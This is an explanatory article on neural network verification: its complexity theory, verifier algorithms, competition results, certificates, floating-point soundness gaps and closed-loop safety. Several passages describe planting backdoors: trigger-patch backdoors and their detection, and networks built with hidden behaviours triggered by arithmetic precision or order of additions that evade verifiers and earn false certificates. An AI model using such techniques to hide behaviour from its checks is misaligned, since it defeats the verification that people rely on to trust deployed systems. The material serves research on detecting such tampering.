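Bollig proves that linear real arithmetic is decidable by a different method, which follows Tarski's clauses one at a time. Each real number is written as an infinite string of binary digits, so 6.5 is 110.1000… or 110.0111…. A Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads infinite strings, reads the digits of several numbers in parallel. Small automata check whether one number is at most another, or whether a third number is the sum of two others, which they do by tracking carries. For "or", the method combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either accepts. For "not", it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the number strings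 the old one rejects. For "there exists x", it erases the row of digits that belongs to x. The sentence is true if the final automaton accepts any string, which is easy to check. Size is a problem here too, because erasing a row and then negating can make the automaton exponentially larger.

### How hard the usual safety question is

Both methods can decide every sentence of linear real arithmetic. The usual safety sentence has only "for all" quantifiers, and more direct methods exist for such sentences.

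Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate.

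Safety of a ReLU network is in coNP because a list of which ReLUs are on or off at a counterexample is a short certificate of a violation. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming (a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities) finds a counterexample in polynomial time.

The problem is also coNP-complete, which means that every other problem in coNP translates into it in polynomial time. Bollig's proof turns logical puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of k clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", and the task is to make them all true at once. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the expression

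1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up one such expression per clause gives a network that counts the true clauses. Real inputs could take values between 0 and 1, so the network gets a further output for each input:

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

This is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The safety property is that the count never equals k while all the further outputs are 0, and it is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on all such puzzles, including scheduling and circuit-design problems encoded this way. Without ReLUs, the same kind of question is a single linear program, so the difficulty comes entirely from the case splits.

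"coNP-complete" does not mean "takes exponential time", though people often read it that way. That reading relies on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have produced claimed proofs that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) treats the matter as settled, but *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported in early November that experts had not yet given their verdict. Even a confirmed disproof would not by itself supply a polynomial-time algorithm, and an engineer cannot use a worst-case result to predict how long one particular network will take.

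### Alternating quantifiers

Questions get harder when "there exists" and "for all" alternate. The polynomial hierarchy arranges complexity classes in levels, with NP and coNP on the first. A typical second-level question is whether there is a choice that works whatever happens next. Checking even one proposed choice is a coNP question.

In 1985 Eduardo Sontag proved that, for arithmetic with real addition, deciding sentences with one block of quantifiers is complete for the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, deciding those with two alternating blocks is complete for the second, and so on. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies the theorem to piecewise linear networks, such as those built from ReLUs. Translating a network into a formula introduces a variable for each hidden value, but these variables add no alternations. The inputs determine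 the hidden values, so each variable can take either "there exists" or "for all" and join the block of the input it depends on.

Backdoor detection is Wurm's main example on the second level. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, that forces the network to choose a particular class whatever the rest of the image contains. A network has such a backdoor if there is a patch such that, for all images carrying it, the network picks that class. This condition has two quantifier blocks. Wurm proves the problem complete for the second level when each pixel of the patch takes one of finitely many values.

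A robustness verifier decides only the inner question, for one given patch. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, no method that makes a polynomial number of calls to such a verifier can decide every case. Practical detectors search heuristically over candidate patches, so a failed search does not show that the network is clean.

If pixel values may be any real numbers, the problem still belongs to the second level, but nobody knows whether it is complete for that level. Wurm's proof fails here because a patch value of ½ can make both a logical variable and its negation count as false, which no value of 0 or 1 can do. Many detectors search over continuous values so that they can follow gradients, and they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. Wurm suggests that in-between values may explain these reports, a conjecture about real detectors supported so far by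 a small constructed example.

### Multiplication and uncertain weights

Linear real arithmetic doesn't allow multiplying two variables together. If we allow such multiplication, sentences can contain polynomials, and Tarski showed that their truth over the real numbers is still decidable. The discriminant is a simple case of his result, since "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. Tarski's method eliminates quantified variables in this way from any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities.

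It also works for the robot controllers with an adjustable factor k. They must satisfy 2 ≤ x − k·(x − 2) for all x from 2 to 10. Eliminating x leaves k ≤ 1, so the safe factors are exactly those that are at most 1.

The running time of Tarski's original algorithm exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. Later algorithms need doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, as Bollig recounts. If the domain is changed to the natural numbers, with the same addition, multiplication and order, no algorithm decides every sentence.

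Sentences that begin with "there exists" and have no other quantifiers are easier to decide. The problem of deciding them defines the complexity class ∃ℝ, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the problems equivalent to it. ∃ℝ contains all of NP, and every problem in it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, though researchers usually consider that unlikely.

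Wurm shows that safety questions go beyond linear arithmetic as soon as the weights are uncertain. In practice, radiation or an attacker can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and analog chips reproduce every weight only approximately. If the robot's controller is w·ReLU(v·x + b) with fixed w, v and b, its formula multiplies the variable x only by constants. If w and v may vary too, the formula contains the product w·v·x of three unknowns, and each further layer can raise its degree.

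The effect is strongest for networks without ReLUs, whose neurons just output their weighted sums. Their safety questions are linear programs when the weights are fixed, but if each weight can vary within an interval, deciding whether some choice of weights and input leads to an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete.

The proof encodes arbitrary systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1, whose solvability is already ∃ℝ-complete. The network's input is fixed at 1, so a neuron fed by a single uncertain weight takes the value of that weight, and neurons can therefore represent the unknowns a and b. To express a·b = 1, Wurm adds an uncertain weight q and uses it on two connections. One multiplies a by q, and the other outputs q. If the unsafe region requires q = b and q·a = 1, reaching it means solving a·b = 1. Equations of the form a + b = c are already linear conditions on the outputs.

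The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete under tighter manufacturing tolerances, even when the intervals shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. The construction needs weights shared between two connections, as in the convolutional layers of image networks. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when every weight appears only once and has its own interval, and when only one weight is faulty.

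For the builders of verifiers, this means that they can't just declare the weights as additional variables. Many existing tools rely on linear constraints combined with on–off choices, and no encoding of that kind can have polynomial size for this problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Wurm's classification also covers questions that arise when people audit or repair a ReLU network:

| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
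|---|---|---|
| Does a risk score never fall when a certain risk factor rises? | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Do all inputs whose outputs lie in a given region lie close together, so that the output reveals the input? | for all pairs of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does every input have a neighbour that gets a different class? | for all inputs, there exists a change | in the second level; completeness open |
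| Can changes to at most k weights, chosen from a finite grid, make the network safe? | there exist weights, for all inputs | in the second level; completeness open |
| Can changes to at most k weights, chosen from a continuous range, make the network safe? | there exist weights, for all inputs | one level above ∃ℝ at most; completeness open |

All of these results concern a single evaluation of the network in exact real arithmetic. Finite-precision arithmetic changes the complexity, and questions about applying the network repeatedly, with no limit on the number of steps, can be undecidable.

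### The exponential function

Sentences about networks that use the sigmoid, eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), or the hyperbolic tangent need the exponential function. Tarski asked whether first-order truth over the real numbers remains decidable when that function is included alongside addition and multiplication. Bollig wrote in April 2026 that the answer is unknown.

Bollig presents a proof that first-order sentences about networks are no easier to decide than sentences that use the exponential without restriction, at least for networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and ln(1 + ReLU(x)), a logarithmic variant of ReLU. A formula can force two numbers to be the input and output of a neuron, so it can also use the inverse of each activation function. For any r between 0 and 1, ln r equals sigmoid⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + ln(1 + r). Exchanging the logarithm's input and output gives the exponential,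 and the two together give multiplication, since r·s = e^(ln r + ln s) for positive r and s. An algorithm that decided every first-order sentence about such networks would therefore also settle Tarski's question.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, there is a method for deciding every first-order sentence about the real numbers with exponentiation. Roughly, the conjecture excludes unexpected algebraic relations among numbers and their exponentials. It would imply, for example, that e and π satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Such relations matter because a decision method must recognise when an expression is exactly zero. Calculating more digits can show that an expression differs from zero, but never that it equals zero.

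Neither problem appears to have been settled since April. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still describes the decidability of the real numbers with exponentiation as a conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) treats Schanuel's conjecture as open and cites only a weak version as proved.

Many individual sentences about sigmoid networks are nevertheless easy to prove. The sigmoid always increases, so for inputs between 0 and 1 its value stays between 0.5 and about 0.731, which is enough to prove a limit of 0.8. But no known method is guaranteed to give an answer for every sentence, including those where the limit is met exactly.

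### How verifiers search

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. A verifier has to handle huge numbers of these combinations at once, and the main technique is bound propagation. The verifier starts with the permitted range of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value.

The simplest version keeps a separate interval for each quantity, and it fails even for the robot. If x is between 2 and 10, the travel u(x) is between 0 and 4, so the interval for the next distance x − u(x) runs from 2 − 4 = −2 to 10 − 0 = 10. The lower end would occur only if the robot stood 2 metres from the wall and travelled as far as it does from 10 metres. Better verifiers track linear expressions in the inputs. Since x − 2 is never negative on this range, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the next distance is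 0.5x + 1 and its lower bound is 2, as required.

Linear expressions are no longer exact when a ReLU can be on for some inputs and off for others. For example, the network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂ outputs y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(−x₂). To prove that y ≥ x₂ when both inputs are between −1 and 1, we need to show that h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − x₂ is never negative for those inputs.

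If each term is bounded separately by an interval, h₁ and h₂ are at least 0 and h₃ and x₂ are at most 1, so the expression is at least −2. Linear bounds are tighter. The graph of h₃ never rises above the straight line between its two ends, so h₃ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5·x₂. Also, h₂ ≥ a·x₂ for any slope a from 0 to 1. Together with h₁ ≥ 0, these bounds show that the expression is at least (a − 0.5)·x₂ − 0.5. The minimum of this bound is −1 when a = 0 or a = 1. The best slope, a = 0.5, raises it to −0.5, which is still too low for a proof.

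The verifier now branches on the sign of x₂. If x₂ is positive, h₂ equals x₂ and h₃ is 0, so the expression reduces to h₁. If x₂ is zero or negative, h₂ is 0 and h₃ equals −x₂, and the expression again reduces to h₁. Since h₁ is never negative, this proves the property without splitting on the first ReLU. This procedure, called branch and bound, drops a branch once the bounds prove it safe and otherwise splits it further. For a ReLU network the splitting eventually ends, because fixing every ReLU leaves only a linear program.

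Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers do the same search using logic. One component chooses which ReLUs are on and off, treating this as a purely logical problem, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent. If they are not, the solver identifies which choices caused the conflict and records that combination so that it is never tried again. *Reluplex*, which checked the ACAS Xu properties in 2017, was an SMT solver.

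Verification time depends mainly on how many ReLUs remain undecided over the input range being checked, so the number of weights is a poor guide to it. A very large network can be easier to check around a single image than a small one is over its entire input space.

### The 2025 verification competition

Developers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an edition with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. These included the ACAS Xu networks and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each task combined a network, a property and a time limit, and all the tasks in a benchmark together could take at most six hours. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The top six were:

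| Place | Verifier | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | SMT-style search that learns from conflicts and uses bounds to detect them |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, with splitting of inputs or ReLUs |
| 4 | CORA | zonotopes, with splitting of inputs and ReLUs |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, first approximate and then exact |
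| 6 | nnenum | star sets at several levels of approximation |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. In the winner's name, α stands for a technique that adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent, including slopes like a in the example above, and β stands for one that incorporates the on–off choices of a branch into the bounds. The two families now overlap, since NeuralSAT combines conflict learning from SMT solvers with an arithmetic check from bound propagation.

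NNV also includes a statistical method, based on conformal prediction, that can handle larger networks and inputs. It gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it does not decide whether the sentence is true.

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Running out of time or answering "unknown" scored nothing. The organisers usually didn't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it. If the counterexample failed, they accepted the answer that the property held. This rule is sensible for a contest, but it means that nobody independently checked answers that the property held, which matter most for safety. An error that all the tools shared, or a violation that none of them found, would have gone unnoticed.

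### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is a record that lets a separate, much simpler program check an answer of "safe". For a ReLU network, it can be the tree of case splits and a short list of numbers for each final case.

The robot example needs one split, on whether the ReLU is on or off. With the ReLU on, a counterexample must satisfy 2 − x < 0 and 0.5x − 1 < 0. Adding 0.5 times the first inequality to 1 times the second cancels x and leaves the contradiction 0 < 0. The multipliers 0.5 and 1 are the certificate for this case. With the ReLU off, the conditions 2 − x ≤ 0 and x − 2 < 0 lead to the same contradiction with multipliers 1 and 1. A theorem that goes back to Gyula Farkas guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory system of linear inequalities.

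The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover all cases and that each sum is a contradiction. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether its code has bugs elsewhere. Anyone who accepts the result has to trust a few hundred lines of simple arithmetic instead of a large program tuned for speed.

A counterexample is always short, but a safety certificate can be very long because it may need an entry for each of an enormous number of cases. If every safe ReLU network had a short certificate of some kind, NP would equal coNP, which nobody has proved.

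The checker also takes the network's weights and the query as given, so it won't detect a mistyped limit. The arithmetic also has to be exact, but α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, which round almost every result.

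## Real numbers in the proof, machine numbers in the controller

A verifier that rounds its own calculations can give a wrong answer about the real numbers. Rounding in the controller causes a different problem, because a correct answer about the real numbers may describe the wrong structure. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a tool has to account for both. Computing with exact fractions in the verifier solves only the first problem.

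### A robot with a coarse motor

Suppose the robot's motor moves only in steps of half a metre and rounds every command up to the next multiple of 0.5. At 2.2 metres from the wall, the controller outputs 0.5·(2.2 − 2) = 0.1. The robot moves 0.5 metres and stops at 1.7, which is too close. If u denotes the distance the robot actually travels, the safety sentence

∀x ((2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → 2 ≤ x − u(x))

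is now false. The sentence and the network's weights are the same as before, and only the interpretation of u has changed.

The counterexamples are exactly the distances strictly between 2 and 2.5 metres. At 2 metres the robot stays still. From 2.5 to 3 metres it travels 0.5 and ends up at 2 metres or more. Beyond 3 metres, the motor adds less than 0.5 to the command, so from x metres the next distance is more than 0.5x + 0.5, which is at least 2.

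Whether the sentence is true depends on the direction of rounding. It is true if the motor rounds down, because the robot never travels further than commanded. It is also true if the motor rounds to the nearest multiple, because every start below 2.5 metres produces a command below 0.25, which rounds to 0.

Whether the sentence is true also depends on the domain. Suppose the controller stores all its numbers, including x, as multiples of 0.5 and still rounds up. Then x has only 17 possible values from 2 to 10, and all of them satisfy the requirement. The sentence is true in this structure because the structure has no element 2.2, but a real robot can still stand 2.2 metres from a wall.

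### Arithmetic with finitely many numbers

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines the two usual formats, fixed-point and floating-point, as finite sets of fractions. A fixed-point number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two. With 8 bits, one of them for the fraction, the format contains the multiples of 0.5 from −64 to 63.5. A floating-point number has the form ±(1 + k/2ᵖ)·2ᴱ, where k and E are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In both formats, the machine's sum or product of two numbers is the exact result rounded to a member of the set.

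Each format gives the symbols of linear real arithmetic a new structure, with a finite domain and different functions for + and multiplication. Some familiar laws fail there. The table uses 32-bit floating-point numbers with the usual rounding to the nearest value, and leaves out the special values for overflow and undefined results:

| Law | Real numbers | 32-bit floating point | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
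| x + y = y + x | true | true | both sides round the same exact sum |
| (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) | true | false | (−2²⁴ + 2²⁴) + 1 = 1, but −2²⁴ + (2²⁴ + 1) = 0 |
| x < x + 1 | true | false | 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ |
| between any two different numbers there is a third | true | false | nothing lies between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³ |

The last law says that the order is dense, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination depends on it. Elimination evaluates the sentence "there is an x greater than 1 and less than 1 + 2⁻²³" as true, but the sentence is false for 32-bit numbers.

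The failure of the second law, associativity, affects every neuron that adds more than two numbers. The result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and on some systems from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore assign each input a set of possible outputs and require every output in the set to be safe. Expressing this takes a relation symbol instead of a function symbol, because a function has only one value for each input. With D(x, y) for "y is a possible output for x", the safety sentence becomes ∀x ∀y ((D(x, y) ∧ P(x)) → Q(y)).

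### Certified networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences, though usually tiny, can overturn a verified result. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each, they took 32 images that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust. They then dimmed each image until the verifier would only just certify it, and looked for a permitted change that altered the class the network assigned when it actually ran.

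Jia and Rinard tried five implementations of the network's convolutional layers from the PyTorch software library, all meant to compute the same function. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 for the digits and 66 for the photographs. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, produced 32 of these successes. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds protected it here. Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN issue a false certificate, but only with a network built for the purpose.

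In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the verifier's calculations. Szász and colleagues later exploited it in the deployed network. They hid a second behaviour in versions of a digit classifier, triggered by the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. The networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when the hidden behaviour was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. One network running on a graphics processor failed when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received them in batches of ten.

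Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four networks it checked. In one of the two, the behaviour depended on precision, and in the other it depended on an unusual order of additions that did not occur in any of the eight environments tested. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch the second behaviour anyway, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use. They also prove that bounds computed with intervals are reliable for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions, but not in general.

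All of these networks were sabotaged, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary networks fail. Murray tested both kinds against a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness over the real numbers. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input (0.5 for the robot's controller). It passes an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than the constant times the permitted change in the input.

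For three ordinary classifiers, Murray found false certificates only when the permitted changes were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the standard sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the weights so that large quantities cancel exactly over the real numbers but leave rounding errors in machine arithmetic. This lowered the digit classifier's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these Murray found a permitted change that altered the class. For the other two models, Murray refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples.

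The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, because they behave almost identically over the real numbers. A larger Lipschitz constant would not help either, because a network that rounds has none. For example, the robot with the coarse motor travels 0 metres from a start at 2 metres but 0.5 metres from a start at 2.0001 metres, and the same jump occurs however close the second start is to the first.

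Rounding is therefore a small risk at ordinary margins for an engineer who trained the network, but it is a serious risk for anyone who accepts a network from a stranger because it has a certificate.

### Ordinary bugs in verifiers

Wrong certificates can also have more mundane causes. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. This produced 206 verification problems for which "safe" was certainly wrong. Versions of three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, still returned "safe" for some of these problems.

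Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of the first two to a shared library. Average pooling averages small patches of an image, and the library computed correct bounds only when the pooling moved by the width of one patch at a time. Otherwise it silently computed wrong ones. This bug, which the developers have since fixed, had nothing to do with rounding. Marabou's developers suspected that its error came from its interaction with an external solver, but nobody found the exact cause.

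The annual verification competition does not independently check "safe" answers, but it now includes problems of this type, which partly make up for that. In the 2025 edition, all of these problems had counterexamples, so any claim to have proved the property probably indicated a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still reports errors in verifiers' answers. In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 solved problems and one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 such answers. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved problems and no recorded errors.

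The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions accepted inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input has to meet its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrules tools that answered "safe". If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the other tools lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another implementation could still give a different verdict in borderline cases.

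### Permission to reason over the real numbers

In version 2.0 of the query language VNN-LIB, users can specify a number type. A query with a type such as `float32` is about the network as it runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a verifier that reasons over the real numbers could answer it wrongly.

Many existing verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them. They added a special type, `real`. Whoever writes a query must choose this type explicitly and then use it throughout. In doing so, they allow the verifier to reason over the real numbers and accept that its answer may not hold for the running network.

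This makes the assumption explicit but does not make it true. Declaring `float32` instead fixes the precision but not the order of the additions, which would have to come from a formal semantics that ONNX lacks. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in VNN-LIB 2.0.

*TorchLean* (2026) makes a similar distinction inside the proof assistant Lean. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its proof checker, so proving anything about them requires extra assumptions. *TorchLean* therefore defines its own 32-bit arithmetic, alongside separate versions for real numbers and for intervals. Its theorems show that intervals computed with this arithmetic enclose the exact results of individual operations.

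### Checking in the machine's own arithmetic

The machine's domain is finite, but trying every element is rarely practical, since five 32-bit inputs already have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations.

Alsmann and colleagues show that, for properties made up of linear inequalities, finding a counterexample is NP-complete in the machine's arithmetic, as it is with exact fractions, so proving safety remains coNP-complete. The hardness proof again turns logical puzzles into networks. It works here because the only weights and constants those networks need are 0, ½ and 1, which every reasonable format represents exactly. The format must also have enough bits to count the clauses.

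Many readers took a 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues to show that machine arithmetic makes verification much harder. According to Alsmann and colleagues, the extra difficulty came from a richer language for properties, which can refer to individual bits. Even with that language, the problem stays NP-complete if the network is already stored in the machine's format. It gets harder when the input consists of a network with exact weights and a number of bits to round it to, because a short numeral can stand for an enormous number of bits:

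| Format to round to | Complexity with properties about individual bits |
|---|---|
| fixed point | PSPACE-complete |
| floating point, exponent of fixed length | PSPACE-complete |
| floating point in general | at least PSPACE-hard, at most NEXPTIME |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME allows certificates of exponential length.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verification of quantised networks, which use such limited number formats, is feasible without asymptotic overhead. That seems optimistic as a forecast for actual tools. Fixing every ReLU as on or off no longer leaves a linear program, because rounding still makes the network a step function with a huge number of steps.

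Experiments with general-purpose software verifiers, which analyse program code including every rounding step, show how difficult this can be. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of these tools on 912 problems. Without added models of library functions, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly and reported nonexistent violations in another 121. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring unsafe programs safe, in 10 cases.

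### Proving a bound on the rounding error

The alternative is to stay with the real numbers and prove a stronger property that leaves room for rounding. The robot's motor adds less than 0.5 metres to any command, so it is enough to show that the next distance would be at least 2.5 metres without rounding:

∀x ((3 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → 2.5 ≤ x − u(x))

With the original meaning of u, this is true over the real numbers because the next distance is 0.5x + 1. The robot with the coarse motor is therefore safe from every start between 3 and 10 metres. Starts between 2.5 and 3 metres are also safe, but the argument does not cover them.

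The size of the allowance has to come from a proof. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the difference covers the error.

Murray derives such a bound for networks with ReLU and similar activation functions. The method first checks that no number can grow too large for the format, then bounds the rounding error layer by layer for every input within the permitted distance of the image. The winning class must lead by enough to cover both the Lipschitz limit and this error. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the separate Python program that applies it has no such proof.

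The new certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted, and took milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It lost few correct certificates except on the CIFAR-10 model, where measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of them. The theory assumes standard rounding and excludes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, whose computed values are themselves rounded.

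Jia and Rinard describe a way to remove the error. If a layer's inputs are all multiples of one step size and its weights are all multiples of another, then every exact product of an input and a weight is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes, and so is every sum of these products. For example, inputs in steps of 0.5 and weights in steps of 0.25 give results in steps of 0.125. As long as the machine's error stays below half of this resulting step, rounding the computed result to the nearest step recovers the exact result, whatever the order of the additions.

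## From one step to a whole run

The robot with the coarse motor is safe for one move from every start between 3 and 10 metres from the wall, but its second move can take it too close. From 3.2 metres, the controller outputs 0.6, the motor rounds this up to 1, and the robot stops at 2.2 metres. There the controller outputs 0.1, the motor rounds this up to 0.5, and the robot stops at 1.7 metres. The one-step sentence does not cover this second move, because it covers only starts of 3 metres or more.

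This robot gets too close from nearly every start. All its moves are multiples of half a metre, so a distance that is not a multiple of 0.5 never becomes one. From such a distance, the robot keeps moving until it is between 2 and 2.5 metres from the wall, and then it moves another half metre, which brings it too close. Only 17 starts are safe in the long run: 2, 2.5, 3 and so on up to 10 metres.

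### The closed loop as a step function

A controller and its surroundings form a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the controller reads next. A step function describes this loop by taking each state to the state one control period later. For the robot with its original motor, the step function is s(x) = x − u(x). A run is the sequence x, s(x), s(s(x)) and so on. If the robot starts at 10 metres, its next distances are 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 metres, and after n moves its distance is 2 + 8/2ⁿ metres.

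Most systems have states with several components, such as positions and speeds. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the next state as

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here F(x) is the rate at which the state changes by itself, B converts the controller's output into its effect on the state, and δ is the length of a time step. The disturbance ε can be any element of a fixed set, so one state can have many successors.

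To make a claim about a whole run, we can unroll a fixed number of steps into one long sentence, prove that no step leaves a safe set of states, or add time to the domain and quantify over it.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017 each limit a single output. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined what happens when an aircraft follows the networks' advice. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft carries out each advisory exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. The system issues a new advisory every second. A run is unsafe if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

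The method rounds the state to a grid before the network reads it. The network then has only finitely many inputs, so a program can run a network of any size or layout on each of them. The search works backwards from the collisions. For each small region of collision states, it computes the states one second earlier and keeps those in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a starting state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

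The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, an aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. The system can therefore cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the system with rounding is safe in that range by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original system, which doesn't round its inputs. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system.

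They also compared the search with random simulation, in batches of 1.5 million encounters:

| | Both aircraft at the same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a collision, 150 million simulations | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When the vertical separation is shrinking, random simulation finds about one collision in 21 million encounters, and it missed the fast collisions. These networks compress an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the collision-avoidance system in service. But the collisions show that a controller can pass many checks on single outputs and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

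### Unrolling a fixed number of steps

To cover two moves of the robot, we give each distance its own variable:

∀x₀ ∀x₁ ∀x₂ ((2 ≤ x₀ ∧ x₀ ≤ 10 ∧ x₁ = x₀ − u(x₀) ∧ x₂ = x₁ − u(x₁)) → (2 ≤ x₁ ∧ 2 ≤ x₂))

This is still a universal sentence of linear real arithmetic, so the usual verifiers apply. But it needs one copy of the network for each step, so fifty steps of a network with 300 ReLUs give a formula with 15,000 ReLUs. If the physics is nonlinear, as it is for anything that turns, the verifier also has to bound each nonlinear function above and below by simpler ones.

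Researchers usually combine two requirements. An avoid property requires that no run enter an unsafe state at any step up to a limit T. A reach property requires that every run enter a goal region by step T. In these properties, "for all t from 0 to T" abbreviates a long "and", and "there exists t from 0 to T" abbreviates a long "or", so the domain still contains only real numbers.

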